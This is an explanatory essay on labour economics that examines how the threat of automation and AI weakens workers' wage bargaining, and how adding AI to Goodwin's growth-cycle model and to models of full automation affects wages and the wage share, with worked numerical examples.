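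The model was meant to explain why wages move so little over the business cycle. In the data, the number of vacancies per job seeker swings about 40 times as much as the real wage. The model matches this ratio, but without automation the ratio falls by 76%, to about 10. The size of the fall is sensitive to the details of the model. In the 2023 draft of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, as the paper came to be called, it is only 36%, according to a summary on progress.org.

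Weak bargaining alone doesn't have the same effect. When Leduc and Liu removed automation and halved *b*, wages still rose in a boom. The example shows why. Without a machine, a worker who gets a quarter of the gain earns 40 plus 15, the same 55 as the worker threatened by the machine. If a boom then raises the output of both people and machines by 10, their wages diverge:

| | Before the boom | In the boom |
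|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no machine | 70 | 75 |
| Worker gets a quarter, no machine | 55 | 57.50 |
| Equal split, with a machine | 55 | 55 |

The machine would now earn the firm 40 instead of 30, which cancels out the worker's higher output. Only a better outside option, such as a rival job offer, could still raise the wage. So the threat of automation could explain Setterfield's puzzle even if workers had lost none of their skill or determination in bargaining.

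Leduc and Liu estimate that automation reduced cumulative real wage growth by about 10% from 2013 to 2018. They estimate that it also lowered unemployment by 2.5 percentage points on average, because creating a position is less risky for a firm that can automate it if nobody suitable applies. Workers therefore found jobs more easily but had less leverage when negotiating their wages.

Their estimate for the wage share deserves less weight. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) puts the US share at 56% at the end of 2018 and estimates that it would have been 59.5% if automation had stayed at its average level. The difference would account for half of the fall since 2000. But a year later, they wrote that the model concerns fluctuations in the share, not its trend.

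The model also uses no data on threats or machines. Leduc and Liu infer both from how pay, productivity and jobs moved, and they acknowledge that a threat to move work abroad would produce similar patterns. The model does not isolate the threat from automation itself, since machines produce about a quarter of output in the long run.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the threat. He compared the pay of American workers with a measure of how easily machines could do their jobs, and found lower wages in the jobs that were easier to automate, even where firms had not automated them. Experience also raised pay less in those jobs. Employers may have needed such workers less, but the effect was larger where unions were stronger, which fits the bargaining explanation better. A union that wins three quarters of the gain in the example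 gets a wage of 85 without the machine and 62.50 with it. Its members lose 22.50, compared with 15 for workers who split the gain equally, because they had been getting more of the gain. They still earn more than workers without a union.

### Why automation weakens most strikes

During a strike, the firm and its workers both have to rely on their outside options. If the firm in the example has no machine, a strike costs it 30 dollars a day per job. With a machine that can run during the strike, it earns 30 instead of its usual profit of 45, so it loses only 15. The threat of a strike is therefore half as strong, even though the firm has become more profitable.

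As in the bakery, the force of a strike depends on how much output it stops, and with enough automation the owner can gain from a strike. For example, a warehouse might have value added of 100,000 dollars a day and pay its 200 workers a total of 50,000 a day. If everything stops when they walk out, the owner loses 50,000 a day. If automated systems keep 60% of the output going, the owner is 10,000 a day better off during the strike, and the strikers can no longer defend their current pay.

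Automation can also make a few workers more powerful. Suppose the owner automates almost everything in the warehouse and keeps ten technicians, who together earn 3,000 dollars a day. If nothing runs without them, a strike costs the owner 97,000 dollars a day, or 9,700 per striker, compared with 250 per striker when all 200 workers walked out. But ten people are easier to replace with contractors than 200, and their leverage doesn't help the 190 who have left. They would also lose it if AI systems learned to do the maintenance.

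The threat of automation also depends on how quickly a firm can carry it out. A robot that takes a year to install won't break a two-week strike, though it will weaken a union that is negotiating a five-year contract. Office software may be a more immediate threat, because a firm whose staff already use AI for half of their work can have it do more on the first day of a strike. Some unions therefore negotiate over automation as well as pay.

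### Signs of weaker bargaining since 2022

Some economists expect AI to have the same effect on office workers. Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, thinks its growing use will weaken the position of workers in Europe, according to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026). Daniel Keum, a professor at Columbia Business School, gave Quartz the example of a junior lawyer who could once demand 20% of what she billed. With AI she bills more but gets 10%, because the firm could use AI instead if she asked for more. She would have to bill twice as much to earn the same.

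The best evidence so far comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They compared American occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT, using an index of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. To separate AI from other shocks, they compared occupations within the same industry or firm and adjusted for how suitable each was for remote work. Wages in more and less exposed occupations had followed similar paths until 2022. The differences below are between an occupation near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) and one near the bottom (the 10th):

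| Outcome | Change in the more exposed occupation, relative to the less exposed one |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, 2025 | 4.9% lower |
| Advertised wage, 2026 | 8.7% lower |
| Starting wage, 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| Employment | No detectable change |
| Workers moving to another job each year | 2.8 percentage points fewer, a fall of 29% |
| Workers leaving for long-term non-employment | No detectable change |

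Pay fell most in junior positions, by about 7.5%, for workers over 40 as well as those in their twenties. Pay in senior positions showed no clear change.

Azar and colleagues also found that, on average, 1% higher pay goes with about 2.3% fewer departures. After ChatGPT's release, this link weakened in highly exposed occupations and changed little elsewhere. Employers can underpay more easily if fewer people leave over pay. Under a textbook formula, the 2.3% figure implies that workers add about 22% more to revenue than they are paid. If it fell to 1.5%, the gap would be 33%.

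We would expect these results if exposed workers kept their jobs but had worse outside options. However, the results concern relative pay, so part of the difference could come from pay gains in less exposed jobs. The exposure index measures what AI could do in an occupation, not what firms use it for. The effect on median wages was also smaller in 2025 than in 2024, when it was 6.7%, so it hasn't grown steadily as AI has improved.

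A white paper from the investment firm Apollo finds that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with little exposure, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026).

More workers fear losing their jobs to AI, though most still feel safe. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American household heads, the proportion with this fear rose from 5% at the end of 2024 to about 10% a year later, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry. Even workers who feel secure in their own job may have a weaker bargaining position, because they have a worse outside option if other employers in the industry are cutting back.

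Workers' bargaining power also depends on how many employers compete for them. *Organizing Intelligence (2026)* models a market in which small human-run firms and AI-run firms compete for workers. As long as the human-run firms survive, workers earn more than their outside option, even if these firms produce little of the output. But AI-run firms that coordinate well enough can grow very large and undercut the human-run firms. In one example, the human-run firms then disappear and wages drop to the outside option. This example is theoretical, but it shows why wages could fall suddenly after a long period of little apparent change.

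### Workers who have gained

The American labour market after the pandemic is the best evidence that workers can still benefit when labour is scarce. Restaurants, shops and warehouses struggled to find staff. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, and that young people without degrees increasingly left for other jobs. Few of them had a union, but being able to leave for a better job was apparently enough to raise their pay.

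This counts against the strongest version of Setterfield's explanation, in which workers' power is near zero, unless that power returns only when the labour market is even tighter than it was in 2019. But it doesn't show that workers as a whole recovered their share of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage share was nearly two points lower in early 2024 than in 2017. Raises for the lowest-paid workers have little effect on that share. If the lowest-paid third of workers receive an eighth of all pay, a 10% raise for all of them adds only about 0.7 points. These workers also had jobs that language models could not do, so their gains are weak evidence of how much a labour shortage would help an accountant or a programmer.

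AI can also strengthen the bargaining position of workers who use it. Suppose it raises the output of the job in the earlier example from 100 to 140 but is useless without a person. The wage then rises from 70 to 90. If AI could also earn the firm 30 on its own, the wage would rise only to 75. With an equal split, the wage changes by half the difference between what AI adds to the worker's output and what it adds to the firm's outside option, so workers gain as long as the first is larger. Their share of the job's output still falls, from 70% to 64% in the first case and to 54% in the second.

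The Boston Fed survey found a small group of workers who may be in this position. About 6% of those who came into contact with AI at work strongly agreed that it had made them more productive. They were less afraid for their jobs than most, and 14% of them, or fewer than one in a hundred of all workers in contact with AI, said that it had made them more likely to ask for a raise. Among those who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive, 21% feared for their jobs and only 3% were more likely to ask for a raise.

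AI can raise workers' productivity without giving them more leverage, because it can also make them easier to replace. Quartz describes a 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which an AI tool raised workers' productivity by 14%, with the largest gains among the least experienced. If a novice with AI can do nearly as well as a veteran, the veteran's employer has a cheaper alternative. However, Azar and colleagues find that pay has so far fallen in junior positions and held up in senior ones, which suggests that experience is still hard to replace.

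### Telling weak bargaining from weak demand

Pay can grow slowly because workers have little leverage or because firms have little need for them. These causes overlap, since a shortage of jobs also worsens every worker's outside option. But they call for different remedies, and indicators other than pay can help distinguish them.

| Indicator | If demand for labour is weak | If demand is healthy but bargaining is weak |
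|---|---|---|
| Vacancies and hours worked | Fall | Hold steady or rise |
| Quits | Fall along with vacancies | Low even though vacancies are plentiful |
| Pay gain on changing jobs | Shrinks along with vacancies | Small even though vacancies are plentiful |
| Strikes | Rare, because employers have few orders to lose | Rare or unsuccessful while employers are busy |
| New union contracts | Small raises while profits are low | Small raises while profits are high |

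Strikes are the hardest of these to interpret. A union may avoid striking because it expects to lose, or because the possibility of a strike gets it what it wants. It helps to look at what strikers win and how much the employer produces without them. Union contracts are easier to interpret, since they record what both sides agreed to, but they cover few American workers in private firms.

The pay gain from changing jobs can also be misleading. If employers everywhere can make the same threat, people who move gain little. But if a few employers underpay staff who feel stuck, the rare worker who leaves may gain a lot. It is therefore best to compare the pay gain with the number of people who move.

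Azar and colleagues found that pay fell without a detectable fall in employment, and this one result fits the right-hand column. The drop in moves between jobs could fit either column, because firms may have advertised fewer positions in exposed occupations, or workers may have found that other employers offered no better pay. Weak demand probably played a part for the youngest workers, given the employment gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found.

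Vacancy data could help show whether the threat of automation or a shortage of work is holding down pay. In Leduc and Liu's main model, cheaper automation leads firms to create more positions while wages fall, and a slump in demand would not have both effects. If vacancies in exposed occupations recover over the next few years and pay does not, the threat of automation will be the much more likely explanation.

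## What happens when AI is added to the Goodwin model

When the threat of automation holds down pay, owners keep more profit. In Goodwin's model, they invest this profit in new capital, which requires workers to operate, and the demand for workers eventually pushes wages back up. AI could interfere with this recovery by making output per worker grow faster, weakening workers' ability to win higher pay when labour is scarce, or doing the work itself.

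Each way of adding AI changes a different part of the model. The calculations put new values into Goodwin's equations, starting from the earlier example (σ = 3, *k* = 0.25, β = 1%, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.93). Results without a named paper follow from the equations alone, and nobody has tested them against data.

### Faster growth in output per worker

Suppose AI saves labour as earlier technology did, but faster, raising the growth of output per worker (α) from 2% to 4% a year. People still operate every machine, but producing a given amount of output takes fewer workers each year.

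Capital now has to grow 5% a year instead of 3% to keep the same fraction of the labour force in work. In an economy with output of 1 trillion dollars and capital of 3 trillion, that takes 150 billion of new capital a year. If owners reinvest a quarter of their profits, they need profits of 600 billion, so the resting wage share drops from 64% to 40%. The resting employment rate rises from 95% to 97%, because wages have to grow 4% a year to keep up with productivity, and workers win raises that large only when labour is scarcer.

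Workers can still end up better off with a smaller share of output if output grows faster. Once the economy reaches equilibrium, wages grow 4% a year instead of 2%, and after about 24 years they exceed what they would have been without AI.

Before the economy reaches the new resting point, however, employment falls for about seven years, from 95% to 88%, because profits at the old resting point are too low to create enough jobs for the new rate of productivity growth. Real wages fall by about 18% before high profits make employment recover. In most of the wage equations that Grasselli and Maheshwari estimated, wage growth responds less to employment than it does in this example. With a weaker response, wages would fall less, but employment would fall further and for longer.

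Owners could prevent the fall in the wage share by investing more, since a smaller profit share would then pay for the same growth of capital:

| Growth of output per worker | Employment rate | Wage share if owners reinvest 25% of profits | Wage share if they reinvest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 64% | 82% |
| 4% | 97% | 40% | 70% |
| 6% | 99% | 16% | 58% |

With productivity growing 4% a year, owners would have to reinvest about 42% of their profits to keep the wage share at 64%. As a group, they have little reason to do so, because their rate of profit at the resting point would be 12% a year instead of 20%. *Endogenous Industrial Cycles in a Reshaped “Neoclassical” Model* (Ryzhenkov, 2016) shows that the more owners reinvest, the lower this rate is.

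The wage share also depends on the capital–output ratio, σ. If AI raised the output of existing machines enough to lower σ from 3 to 1.8, the share would also return to 64%. If AI needed enormous data centres, σ could rise and the share would fall further.

### When investment cannot replace lost jobs

Even if workers received nothing, capital could grow no faster than *k*/σ, which is 8.3% a year in the example. If α + β exceeds this rate, investment cannot replace the jobs that disappear.

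If the labour force grows 1% a year, the employment rate would fall even with wages at zero once productivity grows faster than about 7.3% a year. If productivity grows 10% a year and the wage share starts at 64%, the employment rate would initially fall by 8% a year. With wages at zero, it would still fall by 2.7% a year, halving every 26 years.

American productivity has recently grown about 2% a year, which looks far below this limit. But the limit depends on investment, and if owners reinvested only 15% of their profits, productivity growth of 4% a year would be enough to reach it.

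Something similar happened in the simulations by Caputo Bugallo and colleagues, where employment fell towards zero in 30 of 1,000 model economies. Owners in these economies reinvest all their profits, but part of that investment only replaces worn-out capital. At the median settings of those 30 economies, profits could pay for new capital worth at most 13.0% of the existing stock each year, even with no wages. Keeping employment from falling required 13.7%, to cover both wear and productivity growth. How workers bargained therefore had little to do with these collapses.

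Ryzhenkov considers the limit a drawback of the model, because real wage shares stay positive even when the equations imply that they can't. One likely reason is that productivity growth in the model doesn't depend on wages, so firms keep saving labour at the same pace even when labour costs almost nothing.

### Inventions that respond to wages

If wages make up 64% of a firm's costs, an invention that lets it use 1% less labour lowers costs by 0.64%, while one that lets it use 1% less capital lowers them by only 0.36%. Expensive labour therefore gives firms a reason to look for ways to use less of it. Tavani and Zamparelli (2020) note in *Labor-Augmenting Technical Change and the Labor Share* that two established theories of technical change both predict faster growth in labour productivity when the labour share is high.

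Economists have been adding this idea to Goodwin's model for decades. *Double-Hopf bifurcation in an extended Goodwin model* (Cajas-Guijarro, 2025) traces the work back to a 1981 model by Anup Shah and Meghnad Desai, in which the cycles can die out. Later versions, such as the one in *Growth cycles, induced technical change, and perpetual conflict* (van der Ploeg, 1987), used other assumptions, and some produce lasting cycles.

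Induced invention reduces the fall in the wage share. Suppose that each ten-point rise in the wage share adds one percentage point to productivity growth, and that AI raises this growth from 2% to 4% at a wage share of 64%. As the share falls, firms have less reason to save labour, so productivity growth slows. The economy settles at productivity growth of 2.9% and a wage share of 53%, rather than the 40% it would reach without induced invention.

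It also makes endless job loss less likely, since productivity would have to keep growing by more than 7.3% a year even when labour is nearly free. Such growth is easier to imagine with AI than with farm machinery, because companies improve AI systems to win customers, write software and do research, and the improved systems can also replace people whose wages were too low to justify building systems to replace them.

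#### Marx's farmers as an equation

Marx's farmers, who bought machinery when wages rose, inspired another extension. Cajas Guijarro (2023), in *An Extended Goodwin Model with Endogenous Technical Change*, lets firms add capital per worker faster when the wage share is high, and estimates the strength of this response from American data for 1960–2019:

growth of capital per worker = −0.268 + 0.421*u*

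growth of output per worker = 0.012 + 0.333 × growth of capital per worker

A one-point rise in the wage share thus adds 0.42 points a year to the growth of capital per worker and 0.14 points to productivity growth. The extra productivity growth then brings the wage share back down, which dampens the cycles. They die out if the second coefficient, here 0.333, is above about 0.153, and grow if it is below that.

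The capital–output ratio now varies, and it stops changing only when capital and output per worker grow at the same rate. The second equation then gives growth of 1.8% a year for both, and the first equation gives a wage share of 67.9%. How much owners reinvest no longer affects this share.

AI could raise or lower the resting wage share, depending on whether it mainly gets more out of existing workers and equipment or mainly gives firms new reasons to buy machines. If the part of productivity growth that needs no extra capital rises from 1.2% to 2% a year, the resting share rises to 70.8%. Output then needs less capital, so the same profits create more jobs, and scarce labour raises wages. But if AI leads firms to increase capital per worker 2.3 percentage points a year faster at any given wage share, the resting share falls to 62.5%.

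The figure of 2.3 points comes from the paper's own estimates. They include a correction for the years from 2000 on, when American firms mechanised faster than the wage share alone can explain. The simulation omits this correction and fails to reproduce the fall in the US wage share. Its typical error for the share is 5.9% of the average, slightly worse than the 5.4% that Grasselli and Maheshwari got from the simpler model. With the correction, the resting share would fall by more than five points, which matches the direction of the actual change. But the correction doesn't identify what caused the faster mechanisation, which began two decades before ChatGPT.

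Cajas-Guijarro's 2025 model adds two more influences on mechanisation. Firms mechanise faster when employment is unusually high, partly to weaken workers' bargaining power, and more slowly when demand is strong, because hiring people is quicker than installing capital. AI software might reverse the second effect, since a firm can rent more of it in a day but may need weeks to hire someone.

### Weaker pressure on wages

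Weaker bargaining power has the opposite effect to the stronger unions in the earlier example. If γ rises from 0.93 to 0.95, the average wage share stays at 64%, while average employment rises from 95% to 97%.

This holds only while there are still people to hire. If γ rises to 0.99, wages keep up with productivity only at an employment rate of 101%. At full employment, wages grow 1% a year and productivity grows 2%, so the wage share would fall by 1% of its level each year, from 64% to 58% in ten years and to 32% in about seventy.

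Higher profits can't stop the decline, because nobody is left to hire. If owners keep investing, they end up with machines and no one to operate them. The extreme case occurs in the economies without a union that Caputo Bugallo and colleagues simulated.

Faster productivity growth brings this limit closer. With γ at 0.97, wages can grow 3% a year at full employment, which is enough to keep up with productivity if it grows 2% a year, but not if it grows 4%. An AI boom that both raised productivity growth and weakened workers could therefore start an endless decline in the wage share that neither change would cause alone. *Goodwin Cycles, Distributional Conflict, and Productivity Growth* (2012) raises a related concern, finding that labour-saving technical change makes the wage share respond less to a rise in output.

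The wage share declines endlessly only if the wage equation is a straight line. If wage growth accelerates as unemployment nears zero, there is always some employment rate below 100% at which wages keep up with productivity. With the curved equation from the earlier discussion of full employment, taking six percentage points off wage growth raises average employment only from 95% to 97.7% and leaves the wage share unchanged. The raises that restaurants and warehouses gave after the pandemic suggest that employers bid harder when they run out of applicants, but they have no need to if a machine can fill the vacancy.

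### When firms can replace some workers

In van der Ploeg's 1985 version of the model, firms can substitute capital for labour. Goodwin's endless cycles are then replaced by "either damped conflict cycles or monotonic convergence to balanced growth equilibrium", according to a passage that Ryzhenkov quotes.

Aguiar, in *The Stability Properties of Goodwin's Growth Cycle Model*, derives this result step by step. Firms choose the most profitable mix of capital and labour, and the elasticity of substitution, *e*, lies between zero and one. With Goodwin's straight-line wage equation, the employment equation becomes

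growth of *v* = *k*(1 − *u*)/σ − (α + β) − *e*ρ(*v* − *v*\*)/(1 − *u*)

The last term is new, and σ now changes with the wage share. The new term slows employment growth once employment rises above its resting value, so it acts like friction on a pendulum.

Even a very small elasticity damps the cycle. In the example with *k* = 0.25, an elasticity of 0.01 makes each swing about 30% smaller than the one before. Above about 0.17, there is no cycle, and the economy moves steadily to equilibrium. Ryzhenkov illustrates this with an elasticity of 0.75, in a case where Goodwin's original model would cycle every 22 years. In *Minskyan classical growth cycles*, Bastidas, Fabre and Mc Isaac likewise found that a related model eventually lost its cycles under plausible settings once firms could substitute capital for labour.

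Aguiar also found that the swings get larger if workers become more productive as capital accumulates, for example because they learn from using new machines. But in his examples, an elasticity above 0.0017 outweighs this effect. If the effect is about three times as strong, the elasticity has to be above 0.0052.

Most estimates of the elasticity are far higher than that, yet American data do show a loop. The loop may appear because outside shocks keep restarting a cycle that would otherwise die out, though Ryzhenkov objects that such a cycle would be artificial. It may also appear because real firms substitute slowly, while the firms in these models adjust all their capital at once. A bakery that has just bought ovens, for example, will not replace them just because wages rose last month.

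Where the economy settles matters more for the wage share than the fact that the cycle ends. If the elasticity is below one, the share settles above zero, but AI could push the elasticity above one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) examines such a case, though without using Goodwin's equations. In its main example, 10% more AI capital raises output by about 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, so the labour share falls by about 1% of its level.

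### AI as a substitute worker

If an AI system can do everything a worker does, no employer will pay the worker more than the AI costs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds the same in a model with several kinds of workers. Workers whom AI can replace perfectly earn exactly the price of AI, while those who both build AI and work with it gain.

If AI can replace everyone, the cap on the wage also caps the wage share:

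highest possible wage share = cost of AI per hour of human work replaced × human hours ÷ output

Suppose that this cap starts at 64%, output grows 5% a year and people work the same number of hours as before. If the cost of AI falls 10% a year, the cap shrinks by a factor of 0.90/1.05 each year. After ten years the wage share can be at most 14%. Slower changes in cost give a higher cap:

| Yearly change in AI's cost | Highest wage after ten years (start = 100) | Highest wage share after ten years |
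|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 35 | 14% |
| Stays the same | 100 | 39% |
| Rises 5% | 163 | 64% |

The middle row shows that AI doesn't have to get cheaper to lower the wage share. People could keep their present pay and still see their share fall to 39% as output grows. The cap on the share holds steady only if AI's cost rises as fast as output. That could happen for a while if demand for AI grew faster than the computing capacity needed to run it.

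These are upper limits. The share would be lower if employers cut human hours or if workers accepted wages below the cost of AI. But the cap does not apply to work that AI can't do, and how much of that work remains matters a great deal in the long run.

#### Why the cycle no longer corrects itself

With a wage share of 40% and the other values from the original example, capital grows 5% a year and output per worker grows 2%, so the number of positions grows 3% a year. In Goodwin's model, people fill all of them. Since the labour force grows only 1% a year, labour eventually becomes scarce enough to push up wages.

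If AI systems fill three out of four new positions, the number of human jobs grows only 0.75% in the first year. This is slower than the labour force grows, so the employment rate falls even though profits are high and labour is cheap. If AI fills every new position, the employment rate falls about 1% a year however much owners invest, because they use higher profits to buy more AI and output grows without any hiring.

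If AI takes only some of the new positions, the correction is delayed but still happens. Suppose people keep getting one in four new positions. They eventually hold about a quarter of all positions, and from then on human jobs grow as fast as the total number of positions. The correction fails permanently only if the fraction of new positions going to people keeps shrinking towards zero.

Even then, more jobs might not mean higher wages. In Goodwin's model, a bakery that is short of bakers raises its pay, but a bakery that can rent an AI baker won't pay a person more than the AI costs. If people accept whatever wage that cost allows, nearly everyone could have a job while the wage share collapsed, and the collapse would not show up in the employment rate.

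### Models in which machines need no workers

Van der Ploeg, Aguiar and Cajas Guijarro all wrote about machinery in general rather than AI, and firms in their models always need workers. The two 2026 papers on AI capital let AI compete with workers, but they derive wages from supply and demand and leave out Goodwin's loop between wages, profits and jobs.

*Automation Capital, Income Distribution and Growth with Institutional Wage-Setting* (Zamparelli, 2026) presents the model closest to a Goodwin model with AI workers. In this model, traditional capital needs an operator, and people and machines do that job equally well. Owners decide what fraction of their investment goes into machine operators. If that fraction is below a critical value, the wage share settles at a stable level, which is lower the more owners automate. Above the critical value, the economy moves towards full automation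 and a wage share of zero. In the bakery example, the number of robot bakers then grows faster than the number of ovens, until every oven has a robot baker.

In this model, high wages can put workers out of work permanently, not just for part of a cycle. Zamparelli finds that owners who plan for the indefinite future choose full automation if wages are high and none if wages are low. A union that cares about both pay and jobs therefore asks for a low wage to keep owners from automating. Its members keep their jobs, but they can no longer use their bargaining power to raise their pay.

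Zamparelli's model does not show how an economy would move from Goodwin's cycle to full automation, because it assumes that institutions fix the real wage, which does not respond to employment. A model that combined Zamparelli's treatment of machines with Goodwin's wage equation could show whether a labour shortage speeds up the move by raising wages enough for owners to automate.

Adding AI to the Goodwin model could also help settle whether an investment boom is good for workers. In Goodwin's model, the wage share rises when owners reinvest more, because new capital requires workers. *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Income Distribution in a Two‐Class Economy* (Ogawa, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2025) adds automation capital to a growth model with workers and capitalists and finds nearly the opposite. Once capitalists save more than a threshold fraction of their income, output per person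 grows indefinitely and the income gap between capitalists and workers keeps widening.

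## Whether full automation drives the wage share to zero

The price of AI directly caps the pay of anyone AI can replace. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that the cost of AI also indirectly limits the pay for work that only people do, so the wage share tends to zero even if some such work remains.

### Why the cost of compute limits all wages

The argument assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the amount of compute then grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, where compute includes the energy that machines need for physical work. AI can still be very inefficient at some jobs under this definition. Replacing a therapist, for example, might take so much compute that nobody would pay for it.

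Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Likely examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists as examples.

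Suppose that AI produces energy and people deliver goods. As compute grows, energy becomes plentiful, but the number of drivers still limits deliveries. Each extra delivery becomes more valuable until it is worth moving some compute from energy to deliveries, even if AI is much less efficient at them than people. The same happens with every task that becomes a bottleneck, so AI ends up doing at least part of each one. This is consistent with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which suggests that two countries should each specialise in what they do relatively best. When a large country trades with a very small one, the small one can't supply enough of its speciality, so the large country has to make both goods.

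Once AI does part of the work in every bottleneck, an hour of human work there is worth the compute it saves. If replacing a driver takes 100 units of compute a day and each unit produces 2 dollars of output, employing a driver frees compute that can produce 200 dollars a day elsewhere. No employer will pay the driver more than that. Restrepo assumes that employers compete for workers, which pushes the wage up to the same amount.

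If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes a simple sum:

output = *p* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is AI compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace everyone's work, and *p* is the output of one unit of compute. Restrepo assumes constant returns (doubling both compute and people doubles output), so *p* doesn't fall as compute grows.

Older growth models multiply capital and labour. If output is the square root of machines times workers, quadrupling the machines doubles wages and leaves the wage share at 50%. Restrepo's model adds compute and labour instead, so quadrupling compute leaves the driver's wage at 200 dollars. If *Q* and *H* were equal before, the wage share falls from 50% to 20%.

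People in supplementary work face a similar limit on their pay. If replacing a potter takes compute worth 160 dollars a day, AI would replace potters who earned more than that, so people keep doing this work only because it pays less.

Total wages can therefore be at most *p* × *H*, which gives a limit on the wage share:

highest wage share = *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁷ each, ten billion people would have a total compute, *H*, of 10²⁷ operations a second. The wage share can then be at most 50% when AI compute also reaches 10²⁷, 9% when it is ten times larger and about 1% when it is a hundred times larger. The limit hardly matters before AI compute reaches the human level; at a hundredth of that level, it is 99%.

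The world's computers could perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2007 and 10²¹ in 2023, according to the estimates Restrepo uses. If compute keeps growing a thousandfold every 16 years, it will match human work around 2055, and the limit will fall from 50% to 1% over the next 11 years. These dates are very rough, because the two estimates count different kinds of machines, and AI may need far more or less compute than a brain for the same job. Each tenfold difference shifts the date when compute matches human work by about five years.

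### Pay during and after the transition

Workers can still be paid well when the wage share is near zero. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that compute and people are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and the returns to such resources would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

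Wages can even keep growing if AI also does research, because better technology raises the output of people as well as machines. In Restrepo's formula, the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of compute divided by β, which here measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find (earlier, β stood for growth of the labour force). If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, technology improves 10% a year and output grows 30%. The same equations imply that production workers' wages grow 10% a year, while their share of output falls towards zero.

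How wages change during the transition to full automation depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when that becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful, firms automate work as soon as someone discovers how. Workers whose skills are still irreplaceable may then earn a large premium for a while, but lose it suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of their tasks.

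Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in their published *Discussion*, are less confident that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and automating the rest could still lower pay. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

They also question whether compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. If chips and algorithms both stop improving, each further increase in computing power will cost proportionally more, and compute may stop growing.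 The wage share would then stop falling too, but compute would have to stall early to preserve much of it, because the limit on the wage share is only 9% when AI compute is ten times the human level.

High costs could delay automation even where it is technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that employing people for some visual tasks would remain cheaper than using computer vision for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

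Thompson and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to constant returns. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards services such as healthcare, entertainment and education. Restrepo's formula covers what people enjoy as well as what firms produce, so it assumes that they keep buying things in the same proportions. In sport, audiences pay partly to see human athletes struggle and achieve, so no amount of compute may be able to replace the athletes. Thompson and colleagues think the economy could still grow without limit, as long as AI can do enough of the other work. Whether the wage share falls to zero depends on how much people are willing to spend on the work that humans still do.

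### Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into tiny tasks that differ in complexity, meaning how much compute a machine needs to do them. Teaching economics, for instance, involves recalling theories and reading students' faces. New jobs recombine old tasks. Someone who writes prompts for a chatbot drafts a request, reads the answer and decides whether to try again. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises steadily as technology improves.

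If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will one day be able to do them all. Otherwise, some tasks will always remain for people.

Wages can collapse before automation is complete. The table applies Korinek and Suh's production formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another.

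| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Wage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation raises wages, because it puts idle capital to use and lets people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Later, wages fall as too many people crowd into the remaining tasks. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, some people have to go back to competing with machines, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

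More capital can reverse the fall in wages as long as some tasks still need people. With 90% of tasks automated, raising capital from 10 to 100 units per worker lifts the wage from 1.2 to 30.5 and the wage share from 11% to 55%. At full automation, however, the wage is 1 no matter how much capital there is, so with 100 units per worker the wage share is 1%, as in Restrepo's calculation.

Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the numbers they use for their simulations, capital can grow 18% a year in the long run. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, the outcome depends on how quickly the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks:

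- If it shrinks by 1% a year, output and wages both grow 2% a year, and the wage share settles at about 57%.
- If it shrinks by 12% a year, wages grow 12% a year but output grows 18%. Pay doubles about every six years while the wage share tends to zero.
- If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, capital can't keep up. Wages fall to what a unit of capital earns, and the share tends to zero.

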